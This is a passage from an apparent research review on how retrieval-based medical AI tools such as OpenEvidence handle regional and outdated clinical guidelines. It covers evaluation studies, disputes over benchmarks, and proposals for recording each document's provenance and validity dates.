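In one pair of cases, the patient is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 4.5%. The US edition recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. The International edition follows NICE, which routinely offers statins only when that risk is at least 10%, so a model that prescribes one is correct only in the US version.

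Seven models from Google's smaller Gemini Flash and Flash Lite series answered prompts that named the target region. They worked from memory, with web search, with the matching guideline edition, or with the wrong one. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded each plan on a four-point scale, and only plans with the top grade counted as following the guideline.

These are the average percentages of plans that did so. The researchers report the scores with the matching edition and the changes between conditions, from which the other scores follow:

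| Condition | US cases | International cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 69.2 | 58.1 | 11.1 |
| Web search | 68.8 | 62.3 | 6.5 |
| Matching edition | 82.4 | 77.0 | 5.4 |

Web search narrowed the gap almost as much as the matching edition did, but scores stayed far lower. Web search raised the international score by 4.2 points, compared with 18.9 points for the matching edition. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that a single round of searching can return American or older sources that compete with the right one.

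Some wrong answers included references to NHS pathways, or advice to call 999 for an ambulance, but used American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. A British doctor who saw the familiar terms could easily assume that the medical advice was British too.

All seven models scored lower with the wrong edition than with no document. This happened on both US and international cases, so the problem is not confined to American advice used abroad. Using the wrong edition is a source error because the edition was accurate and current but did not apply to the case.

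The test gave each edition directly to the model, so it did not measure how often a retriever would choose the right one from a corpus that held both. Two monographs with the same title and similar text could be hard to tell apart. A separate test of search used a catalogue that contained only US editions. Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five of the 354 titles, and its choices included the right one in 97.3% of treatment cases and 56.1% of diagnosis cases.

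### Old and new editions of the same monograph

Bergamaschi and colleagues used the same method to test revisions over time. They compared US monographs from December 2025 with those from September 2026 and found substantive clinical changes in 140 of the 283 monographs that BMJ had revised. They turned these changes into 630 cases.

In one case, a 57-year-old man has mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Under the earlier advice, doctors would start with changes to diet and exercise, because drug treatment began at a risk of 10%. The 2025 American guideline lowered that threshold to 7.5%, so he now qualifies for a drug as well.

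Without documents, the models followed the new advice in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 points, while providing the revised monograph instead raised it by 15.0 points, to 85.9%. Every model did much worse with the superseded monograph than with no documents.

This supports Ahmed and colleagues' finding that outdated documents can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Their documents were one-line recommendations, whereas these were full monographs, which are much closer to what a working system might retrieve. However, the fall in the average score does not show how many correct answers became wrong.

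Even with the current monograph, about 14% of plans fell short, and the shortfall was larger on the regional cases. The monograph's length seems to be one reason. On a separate set of 3,200 US cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guideline 92.4% of the time when given the full monograph and 96.2% when given only a condensed version of the relevant section.

In one of those cases, a patient with back pain and measurable weakness in the foot needed an MRI scan straight away. The model usually ordered the scan when given the short section, but usually delayed or declined it when given the whole monograph, because it applied a rule meant for uncomplicated back pain. This is the kind of reading error that ChronoEvo measured.

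### A Google test of Google models

Sixteen of the 17 authors work at Google, and its parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. Gemini models wrote the cases and answered them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the seven models tested, also graded the answers.

After the researchers adjusted the grader's instructions to match physicians' ratings of 200 AI-written plans, the grader gave the same grade as the physicians on 89% of those same plans. All 200 came from US monographs, and physicians had judged only one to be a major deviation. The researchers acknowledge that no one has checked the grader separately on the regional or updated cases.

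Bias towards Gemini would matter most if the study compared Gemini with another company's models, which it doesn't. Bias is less likely to explain the differences between conditions, because the same grader scored the same models each time. The grading criteria are a larger concern because they came from the monographs themselves. A model given the matching edition has the text on which the criteria were based, so the 15.0 and 18.9 points measure how well models can follow BMJ's advice when they have it, not how much patients would benefit.

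The 11.1-point gap also applies only to cases built around a difference between editions. It should be much smaller on questions where guidelines agree. The International edition is not specific to any country, so a doctor in Kenya could follow it exactly and still depart from Kenyan guidelines.

The study also tested whether AI advice helped doctors. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 cases, then revised them after seeing a plan from Gemini 3 Flash. The share of plans that followed the guideline rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, and the grading penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests, which favours long lists. All 200 cases came from US monographs, so the result does not show whether doctors would notice advice meant for another country.

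### French and Chinese models with American habits

For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 brain and spine imaging cases where an American guideline conflicted with one from France, the UK, Canada or a European body. In March and April 2025, they gave the cases to GPT-o3 from the US, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China. Two radiologists judged the answers.

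When the prompt contained only the case, Mistral, DeepSeek and GPT-o3 each agreed with the American guideline in 27 of 30 answers. When the researchers translated the cases into French, Mistral still agreed with it in 24 answers, DeepSeek in 25 and GPT-o3 in 26.

An American answer to an English question that names no country is not necessarily wrong. Even French is only a hint, since people speak it in many countries. The stronger evidence comes from prompts that named the guideline to follow. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 30:

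| Model | US guideline named | Non-US guideline named | Non-US, with web search | Non-US, with the guideline supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26 | 9 | 15 | 26 |
| GPT-o3 | 23 | 11 | 24 | 27 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 9 | 19 | 24 |

Naming a non-US guideline was not enough, probably because the models did not know its contents well. Web search helped GPT-o3 most, and providing the full document helped all three models. The abstract reports accuracy above 90% for every model with the document, but the detailed results, which include US guidelines, are 95% for GPT-o3, 90% for DeepSeek and 87% for Mistral. The researchers tested web search and the full document on the companies' public websites but ran the earlier conditions through developer interfaces, which could account for some of the change.

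The preference for American guidelines also appeared in MedGemma 1.5, a small Google model trained for medical text and images. It chose the American option in 19 of the 30 English cases, and its answers in the other 11 matched neither guideline. When the prompt named a non-US guideline, the model answered one of 30 cases correctly.

### Bias in model memory and bias in the corpus

Suppose a doctor in Lille asks which scan to order for a suspected stroke, and the system recommends CT, as American guidance does. The answer could have come about in several ways:

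- The system retrieved nothing useful, and the model relied on what it had learned in training.
- The corpus holds only the American guideline, which is a source error.
- The corpus holds both guidelines, but the retriever returned the American one, which is a search error.
- The model received the French guideline and still recommended CT, which is a reading error.

The imaging study mainly measured the first. Bazerbachi and colleagues attribute it to the large share of English and American text in training data. The French and Chinese models behaved much like the American one, which fits that explanation, but the researchers could not inspect the training data. Answers that were still wrong when the model had the guideline were probably reading errors, although the software may also have extracted some of the text badly.

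Supplying the wrong BMJ edition lowered scores even on US cases, where the models' memory was strongest. A corpus can therefore cause a regional error that the model would not have made without it.

Neither study measured how much American documents dominate the corpora of working systems, but the medical literature gives reason to expect that they do. Bazerbachi and colleagues cite an analysis of 77 lung cancer guidelines from various countries, in which American research made up 30.6% of the citations and no other country reached 15%. A system that searches research papers would draw on similar literature even if its retriever had no preference for any country.

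A hospital in Lille could gain a great deal by adding French guidelines to its corpus, but would gain little by choosing a French model over an American one. It would also have to label each document with the country it applies to, so that the search could exclude those that don't apply in France.

The system needs the patient's location, and guessing it from the language of the question is unreliable. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires.

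Professionals also disagree about whether the language of a question should affect the answer. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people who work in medicine, language technology or anthropology. Respondents could choose between answers that stay the same in every language and answers that reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language. Among medical professionals, 57% in the US chose answers that reflect the culture, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. The survey did not offer the simpler option of asking for the patient's country and using the guideline that applies there.

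### Adapting OpenEvidence for Rwanda

Both BMJ editions mainly reflect wealthy health systems, and in many countries their advice can depend on drugs and tests that a clinic does not have.

OpenEvidence is trying to adapt its product to low-resource settings with two partners, the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives and Rwanda's national health agency, the Rwanda Biomedical Center. Resolve to Save Lives announced the project in January 2026 in *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting*. Forty-five Rwandan physicians and nurse clinicians have free access to the service and evaluate its answers. They flag those that fall short, for example because a recommendation assumes a drug approved in the US. OpenEvidence plans to use their reports to change how the service retrieves information.

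Having clinicians flag problems could reveal some that a comparison of guidelines would miss, such as a recommended test that is available in the capital but not in a rural clinic. Clinicians would notice that a drug is unavailable, but they may overlook a treatment threshold based on American disease rates because it looks reasonable.

OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said the company was "encouraged by the early results." The announcement gives no figures, such as the number of answers the clinicians flagged, and does not state what the company changed or whether later answers were better. The project so far shows how a company can collect local knowledge, but there is no public measurement of whether that made the advice more suitable.

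Two other studies provide related evidence but don't resolve the question. Hart (2026), in *International Telemedicine Program*, entered 50 cases from African clinicians into OpenEvidence and compared its answers with those of volunteer physicians, most of them in the US. OpenEvidence recommended immediate treatment in all 50 cases, and the physicians did so in 29. It listed warning signs in 26 cases, and the physicians did so in four. Hart counted only whether each element was present, not whether it was correct or whether the clinic could provide the treatment, so a long answer full of unavailable tests would have scored well.

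The second study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), did assess quality, but it tested general models rather than OpenEvidence. On questions from Rwandan health workers, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o averaged about 4.5 out of 5 across 11 measures and scored higher than local clinicians. Scores fell slightly when the models answered in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language.

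Better advice may still not improve patients' health. A network of clinics in Nairobi worked with its own clinicians to tailor an AI safety check to Kenyan guidelines and local disease patterns. In a later randomised trial of essentially the same system, summarised by Bergamaschi and colleagues, the check improved the quality of treatment plans but did not significantly reduce the share of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days.

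## OpenEvidence in clinical use

The Rwandan project is a small part of OpenEvidence's work. The company mainly serves US doctors, who ask about diagnoses, treatments and drug safety and get answers with citations. It released the service in 2023 and gives registered health professionals free access, according to *OpenEvidence* (Philip and Kurian, 2026), a review for medical librarians. The company has made its money from advertisements shown to those users and now also signs deals with hospitals, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). Investors have valued it at $12 billion.

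### Use and availability

The usage figures all come from the company, and they measure different things. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, cites the company's claim that more than 40% of US physicians, about 400,000, consult the service daily. The company later claimed that almost two-thirds actively use it. In an announcement with the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian, it said that a majority of US physicians use it daily. It also reports that doctors submit more than a million questions a day. That would be two or three for each of 400,000 daily users, so the lowest of the usage claims is at least plausible.

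Use of OpenEvidence could grow further. The company announced on 3 December 2026 that any US hospital can build the service into its electronic health records for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

Doctors in the EU and the UK have had no access to OpenEvidence since April 2026 (Telecare Aware, *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*). In a notice reproduced in WWWhatsnew's *OpenEvidence* (2026), the company attributed the withdrawal to "mounting regulatory uncertainty" about AI systems and named the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The company has since expanded elsewhere, and Landi (2026), in *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*, reported a September plan to reach physicians in low- and middle-income countries across Africa and Asia.

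### What the service searches

OpenEvidence has agreements with several major publishers of medical evidence. Pharmacy Times (2026) lists the JAMA Network, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (which writes American cancer guidelines) and Cochrane as official partners. The American Diabetes Association joined them in December 2025, and under its agreement, feedback from clinicians also helps the association find where its guidelines leave doctors uncertain. *Open Evidence*, a UBC Wiki page by librarians, adds that the service covers PubMed, which has more than 35 million publications.

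Agreements of this kind could fill gaps in the corpus that better search could not, by licensing the full text of articles. PubMed supplies abstracts, which often leave out doses, exclusions and follow-up schedules. But a list of partners does not show which articles the service holds, from which years, or how quickly it removes a guideline that its publisher has replaced. The Mayo Clinic's library warns users that the extent of the content searched "is unclear" (Hoy, in *Does the Library subscribe to Open Evidence?*). Mayo's start-up programme supported the launch of OpenEvidence, but the clinic does not control the service. Librarians, who would be well placed to check the collection, do not get access to it, according to the UBC page.

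The company has been more open about how it rates evidence. In July 2026 it launched EvidenceGrade, which OpenEvidence (2026) says lets physicians see the strength of the evidence cited beneath each answer. The feature uses GRADE, a standard framework for rating the certainty of medical evidence (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). A language model assigns a letter grade based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results.

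EvidenceGrade rates the papers that an answer cites, so a doctor could see from the grade that the answer relies on small observational studies. The grade is less likely to show that the evidence is out of date, because it does not account for newer trials that the search missed. For example, an answer that cited only the early beta-blocker trials might earn a good grade.

### Real references

OpenEvidence appears to have solved the well-known problem of language models inventing references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, gave it 150 standardised prompts and checked all 4,979 citations in the answers, an average of 33 per answer. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. If the citations were independent, zero in 4,979 would put the true fabrication rate below about one in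 1,700 (with 95% confidence). Citations in the same answer share a topic, so they are not fully independent, but the rate is clearly very low.

Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals. They clustered in a few journals more in some specialties than in others. This may be harmless, since in some fields a handful of journals publish most of the important trials. It could also reflect the licensing agreements, if the service favours partners' articles or finds them more easily. In that case, doctors in some specialties would see a broader range of evidence than doctors in others, and they couldn't tell this from the answers.

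Lotan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the references support the claims attached to them. A citation can be genuine, recent and prestigious but still concern the wrong patients or contradict the sentence it follows. The systematic review found this weakness in other evaluations, where OpenEvidence made errors of interpretation despite accurate citations. A retracted paper also counts as a real reference, and OpenEvidence had trouble identifying retractions.

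### A dangerous dose and research that did not apply

Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined how OpenEvidence uses its sources by asking it specific questions about drug treatment, and published the errors in a clinical pharmacy journal. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that one answer recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug. Another answer, to a question about managing a miscarriage, summarised research that did not apply.

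Either error could have arisen at any stage:

| Kind of error | The heart drug dose | The miscarriage research |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A document in the corpus gives a wrong dose, or one for a different use | The corpus has no study that fits the question |
| Search | The passage with the right dose did not reach the model | A suitable study was in the corpus, but the search returned another |
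| Reading | The model had the right dose and misstated or misapplied it | The model overlooked a mismatch between the study and the question |

The published account does not show where the wrong dose came from. A pharmacist can see that the number is wrong, but tracing the error requires the passages that the model received, which only the company has.

The miscarriage answer involved at least a reading error. The model presented the research as relevant when it was not, and the university describes the research as "misread." A notice from a group of Wisconsin health librarians, WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), also identifies inaccurate summaries of sources as a central finding. A search error or a coverage gap may have come first, because the model would have been less likely to use an unsuitable study if it had retrieved a suitable one.

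These examples show that such errors occur, but not how often. One occurred in a task for which some experts consider the service well suited. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical research centre, told Spichak in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups "like a drug dose" and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools alongside other resources. For a dose, that could mean checking the drug's official label, which takes less time than reading a trial.

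### Early evaluations and the *Nature Medicine* comparison

The systematic review covers eleven studies published between 2024 and 2026. Eight evaluated OpenEvidence as the main subject and three used it as a comparator. OpenEvidence did best on structured questions that guidelines answer, and its accuracy varied on complex cases. The reviewers consider the evidence limited for a service with so many users, since many of the studies were small or confined to one narrow field. The company updates the product continuously, so two studies a few months apart may have tested different systems.

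Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, published a larger and more contentious test in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI version of a widely used clinical reference work, with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, 500 conversations from HealthBench (developed by OpenAI) and 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. The general models beat both clinical tools on all three sets.

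The 100 real questions provide the best evidence, because the physicians who graded the answers did not know which system had written them. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three physicians grading each answer. The study's *Peer Review File* (2026) reports average scores of 3.52 to 3.62 for the general models, 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. All twelve physicians ranked the general models higher. However, no system produced significantly more harmful content or invented facts than the others.

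OpenEvidence's low score for clarity, 2.84, explains part of its deficit. If the overall score is a plain average of the four component scores, the other three average about 3.37, which is noticeably closer to the general models' overall scores but still below them.

### Why these results do not isolate the corpus

In the NYU study, Google's AI-generated search summaries, which draw on the open web, scored 3.27, about the same as OpenEvidence with its licensed journals. The systems also differ in their language models, search methods, instructions and answer formats, so the similar scores don't show that a curated medical corpus adds nothing. A weak model with an excellent corpus could score the same as a strong model with a poor one.

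The NYU researchers also had to type every question into the clinical tools' websites by hand, because the companies did not provide an API, which lets software query a system directly. They queried the general models through APIs. One peer reviewer objected that a website's hidden instructions and length limits can change the answers. The reviewer also noted that the study did not compare the quality of citations, which would have come closest to testing the sources.

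The systematic review has the same limitation, since it mostly summarises the performance of a finished product. To isolate the effect of the corpus, researchers would have to change only the documents, as Bergamaschi and colleagues did, or at least examine the retrieved passages, as Kim and colleagues did. Outsiders cannot do either with OpenEvidence as doctors see it.

### The company's replies

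OpenEvidence responded to the NYU study by asking *Nature Medicine* to retract it and apologise publicly. Spichak reports the company's two main accusations.

The company's first objection is that the public tests were contaminated because the general models had probably been trained on the questions and answers. Nadler, the company's founder and chief executive, told Palmer that OpenEvidence had made "the active choice" not to train on them. This is a fair objection to the MedQA and HealthBench results, and the peer reviewers had raised it before publication. It does not apply to the 100 NYU questions, which were never public. The company objects to those because the researchers did not explain how they chose them. The company also appears less opposed to public tests when it does well on them. In September 2026 a new OpenEvidence model, Darwin, scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s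 new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

The company's second accusation is that the authors did not disclose a conflict of interest. It says they had asked for API access to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stands by its results and disclosed its interests as the journal and the hospital require. UpToDate's narrower criticism was that the sample was limited and not reproducible, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers.

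Three days after the NYU study came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite result. In their study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing their origin. The main measure was the win difference:

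*D* = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that wins 50 of 100 comparisons, loses 25 and ties 25 has a win difference of 25 points. OpenEvidence's win difference was 24.7 points for accuracy and 38.8 for the quality of its sources. Claude and Gemini were close to zero for accuracy, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1.

The two studies differ in ways that could each favour the winner:

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
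|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100, from users of a GPT system | 620, from users of OpenEvidence |
| Physicians | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method | Scored each answer separately | Chose between two answers |
| Possible bias | The company alleges a competing product | The company supplied the questions and ran the survey |

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. Just over half of those who completed it had accounts with the service, but OpenEvidence also won among those who did not. On HealthBench questions, which OpenEvidence had not supplied, its lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points but remained significant.

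The result for source quality is weaker than it looks, because in the main analysis the physicians saw the answers without their citations. They must have judged the sources from what the text mentioned. A smaller group that saw the citations gave broadly similar ratings, but the typical comparison took about two minutes, which is hardly enough time to open the papers and check them.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of questions matters more than either side acknowledged. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten systems and ranked OpenEvidence seventh on standardised cases but first on real-world ones. The research network ARISE built a safety test, NOHARM, from real requests to specialists. Palmer reports that four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, gave severely harmful advice in 2.9% to 5.4% of the test's cases, compared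 with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. The most common severe error was omitting a critical recommendation. On present evidence, OpenEvidence seems safer than a general model on some kinds of questions and less helpful on others. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of either difference comes from its documents.

### What reaches the patient

According to the systematic review, OpenEvidence often reinforced doctors' decisions instead of changing them. This limits the harm from a wrong answer when the doctor already has a sound plan, because the answer harms the patient only if the doctor acts on it. But an answer that supports a mistaken plan with thirty real citations could make the doctor harder to dissuade.

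*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) summarises a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's errors add up rather than cancel out. This could happen, for example, through the wording of questions. A doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis will probably ask how to treat it, and the retriever will then look for papers on treating the wrong condition.

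Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a doctor would get 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and the AI tool 50. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about 5 decisions, and in the tool's other 45 errors, its answer conflicts with the doctor's own correct view. If the doctor's assumptions shape the questions put to the tool, perhaps 40 of its 50 errors fall on decisions the doctor also gets wrong. The tool is just as accurate, but the doctor now loses the warning that disagreement provides in 40 cases instead of 5.

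The ARISE study included a controlled trial of how doctors use AI advice, although it tested GPT-5.4. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to GPT-5.4, conventional resources or a tool of their choice. Doctors with the AI did better on the safety test, but they frequently ignored good advice, which limited the improvement. Because none of the advice was deliberately wrong, the trial cannot show whether doctors reject bad advice as readily as good. Testing that would require giving some doctors answers with planted errors, such as an overdose or a withdrawn guideline.

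OpenEvidence (2026) emphasized a different result of the same study, announcing that physicians who could choose any tool had picked its service more often than all other chatbots combined. These choices measure how much physicians trust the service, and that trust is useful only if it matches the service's accuracy.

Nadler argues that it does. He told Palmer that doctors start with questions whose answers they know, use the replies to judge the service, and then branch out. This is a sensible way to test a tool, but it works best on settled subjects that the doctor knows well. It is harder to apply to recently reversed advice and unfamiliar drugs, where the doctor has no answer to compare. A doctor who learned the old advice might even judge an outdated answer to be correct.

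The Sensible Medicine essay on stents gives doctors two warning signs: no citations from the last two years, and a confident answer on a subject they know is contested. The first should be rare because most of OpenEvidence's references are recent, but a recent paper can still repeat outdated advice. The second helps only doctors who already know about the dispute.

No one knows whether any of this changes patients' health. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves outcomes. Nadler has proposed comparing readmissions, medical errors and deaths across health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Ethan Goh, who directs ARISE, thinks such a study is possible but warns that researchers would have to account for many other differences between the hospitals. They would also need to know which version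 of the service each hospital used and when, but OpenEvidence's API had no version number when Feng and colleagues tested it in June.

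## Recording where each document comes from and how long it is valid

A document's text can't show that its publisher later replaced or retracted it, so someone has to record this separately. A document's provenance is the record of its origin, version, dates and later changes. A retrieval system can use this record to exclude the document, rank it lower or attach a warning.

Some systems store only part of this record. *MED-COPILOT* (2026) describes an assistant that searches 118 guidelines from the World Health Organization (WHO) and 525 from NICE. The assistant labels each passage with details such as its source, section title and position in the text. These labels help a doctor find the passage but do not show whether the advice still applies.

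In *PRISMA*, Neves, Correa and colleagues (2026) describe the fuller record that their company, Pharmdata, keeps for more than 16,000 official documents about medicines in Brazil. The record gives each document's issuer, type, download date and fingerprint, and marks it as current or old. For one brand of the painkiller dipyrone, the archive holds five successive versions of the leaflet, from February 2024 to January 2026. Brazilians can buy dipyrone without a prescription, but the US, the UK and France ban it because of a link with agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. Even the current Brazilian leaflet would therefore be the wrong source for a doctor in London.

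### The fields of a record

The Spanish rectal cancer guideline provides an example. Its 2021 edition reserved "watch and wait" for trials and selected patients, and its 2025 edition made it an option after a well-documented complete response. These are possible records for that recommendation, with invented dates, grades and fingerprints:

| Field | 2021 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Spanish guideline group | Same group |
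| Version | 2021 | 2025 |
| Issue date | 1 March 2021 | 1 May 2025 |
| Valid from | 1 March 2021 | 1 May 2025 |
| Valid until | 1 May 2025 | Blank |
| Replaced by | 2025 edition | Blank |
| Country or institution | Spain | Spain |
| Intended patients | Rectal cancer, complete response | Rectal cancer, complete response |
| Strength of evidence | Low | Moderate |
| Retraction status | Not retracted | Not retracted |
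| Fingerprint | 7c1e… | a94b… |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

The last row is there because a blank end date could mean either that the advice still applies or that nobody has checked.

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the text. Changing a single character produces a different code, so a system that compared fingerprints would have detected the CDC's new wording on vaccines the next time it downloaded the page. The fingerprint can't show whether a change matters, because minor edits to wording or links change it too.

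The strength of a recommendation needs two fields, because a panel can firmly recommend a treatment on expert opinion alone. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) built a corpus from four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines. They stored the class of each recommendation, which is how firmly the society recommends something, separately from the level of evidence behind it.

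The record should also name the grading scale. *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph* gives guidelines and expert consensus the same top grade, while *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* puts consensus statements in a second tier, below evidence-based guidelines.

*Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends recording the version of the source separately from the version of the software that extracted its contents. In the German stroke study, for instance, the extraction software made a guideline table unreadable. If both versions were recorded, developers could find every other document that the same software had processed.

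### From download to citation

Suppose a doctor in Madrid asks on 5 December 2026 whether a patient with a complete response can avoid surgery. The corpus contains both Spanish editions.

The record has to be in place before the question arrives. When the developer first loads the 2021 edition, software copies the record to every passage so that none loses its date. When the 2025 edition comes out, someone adds the end date and the successor's name to the old record. Zeng and colleagues organised ChronoEvo in this way, with 308 links between successive editions. The developers of the clinical reasoning benchmark can also use such links to find every grading criterion that a guideline change affects.

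At search time, the system applies a rule to each document *d*, where *t* is the date of the question:

keep *d* if valid-from(*d*) ≤ *t* < valid-until(*d*), the country matches, and *d* is not retracted

The 2021 edition fails because its validity ended on 1 May 2025. The 2025 edition passes because the rule treats an edition with a blank end date as still valid. If a lawyer asked what the guideline recommended in 2023, the same rule would select the 2021 edition, which is a good reason to keep old editions in the archive.

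The model then receives the 2025 passage with a notice such as "Issued in Spain in 2025. Replaces the 2021 edition, which limited watch and wait to trials and selected patients." Finally, ordinary software builds the citation from the record, so the model can't invent it. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system, builds citations this way, giving the source, section and page of an American guideline. The Madrid doctor's citation would also show the edition, the country and the date of the last check.

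Here the record prevents the system from presenting the 2021 restriction as current advice. For a doctor in Munich, the country rule would remove both Spanish editions. If the corpus held no German guideline, the system could report that instead of giving Spanish advice.

Other errors would remain. The retriever could miss the 2025 passage, or the model could leave out the requirement for a complete response, as many models did with similar conditions in ChronoEvo. If a large trial in 2026 contradicted the 2025 edition, the record would still show the edition as valid until the guideline group acted.

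### Four uses of the record

A system can use the same record in four ways, and they differ in what happens when the record is incomplete:

| Use | Effect on the 2021 edition | If the end date is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | Software removes it | It stays, unless the filter drops all such documents |
| Ranking weight | It moves down the list | It may keep its place |
| Statement in the prompt | The model reads that it no longer applies | The model sees only the years |
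| Warning to the user | The doctor sees a warning beside the citation | The doctor sees an ordinary citation |

Masimov and colleagues come closest to a medical test of hard filters. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about the four ESC guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into separate claims and checked each one against five retrieved passages. The researchers then reviewed every claim it had flagged, and a physician confirmed 59 distinct false claims. They compared four ways of retrieving the passages, with three runs of each:

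| Passages searched | False claims caught, of 59 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Large passages, no filter | 42 | 44.7% |
| Small passages, no filter | 42 | 46.8% |
| Small passages, right guideline only | 43 | 45.2% |
| Small passages, right guideline and section | 47 | 50.6% |

Filtering by guideline made almost no difference, probably because the four guidelines cover different subjects and the retriever already separated them well. Adding a filter by section caught a few more false claims, though with 59 claims this could be chance. The researchers had also written each question from a known section, so they knew which one to search, an advantage that a working system would lack.

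The corpus had only one edition of each guideline, all from the same society, so the study could not test filtering by date or country. No medical study seems to have tested either filter in a working system. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that results differed greatly depending on whether models received the right or wrong edition, which suggests that such a filter could help a great deal, but they gave the models the edition directly.

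A filter can also reject every passage a search returns. Masimov and colleagues' search software could not filter as it searched, so it fetched 100 passages and kept the first five that passed the filter. In a corpus full of old and foreign editions, all 100 could fail even if the 101st were valid.

A filter also cannot remove what a model has memorised. In the ESC study, 37 of the 606 flags concerned claims that followed a different edition from the one in the corpus. The model had written those answers without seeing any document.

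Ranking weights are gentler, and their measured effects are small. With correct dates, the re-ranker that Ahmed and colleagues built reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph* tested weights for the grade of evidence in sports rehabilitation:

score = *a* × *s* + *u*

Here *s* is the passage's relevance to the question, and *u* is 0 for the top grade and must stay the same or fall with each lower grade. The researchers estimated the values of *u* and the multiplier *a* from the passages that supported the reference answers to 983 questions.

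On 327 other questions, the weights moved stronger evidence up the list, and the study's measure of high-grade supporting passages among the top 12 rose from 0.362 to 0.473. The answers hardly changed, though. Removing the weights from the full system lowered coverage of key facts from 0.830 to 0.822, and the match with details such as the patient group and treatment from 0.788 to 0.768. This may be because the system already searched guidelines separately, so strong evidence reached the model even without the weights.

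Sun and colleagues found a larger effect, but with one small model and at most 300 exam questions. Llama-3.0-8B's best score fell from 44.0% to 40.0% without their reliability score, and to 34.7% without the step that compares the patients in each study with the patient in the question. The model scored higher than 34.7% with no evidence. The field for intended patients may therefore deserve at least as much care as the grade of evidence, although Sun and colleagues' system had no such field and worked out the match from the text.

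The strongest result is for explicit validity statements, which led the two large models in Ahmed and colleagues' test to switch answers almost every time. Dates alone rarely did. However, the models were choosing between two preset answers about a single document, and the study does not report medicine separately. Nobody appears to have tested such statements on long clinical answers drawn from several passages.

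No medical study seems to have measured how such warnings affect users. A trial could show doctors the same outdated answer with and without a notice that a newer edition exists, then count how many change their plan. The result is hard to predict because doctors in the ARISE trial often ignored good advice from an AI system. Doctors could also stop reading warnings that appear often, as already happens with older prescribing software.

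### Records from guideline publishers

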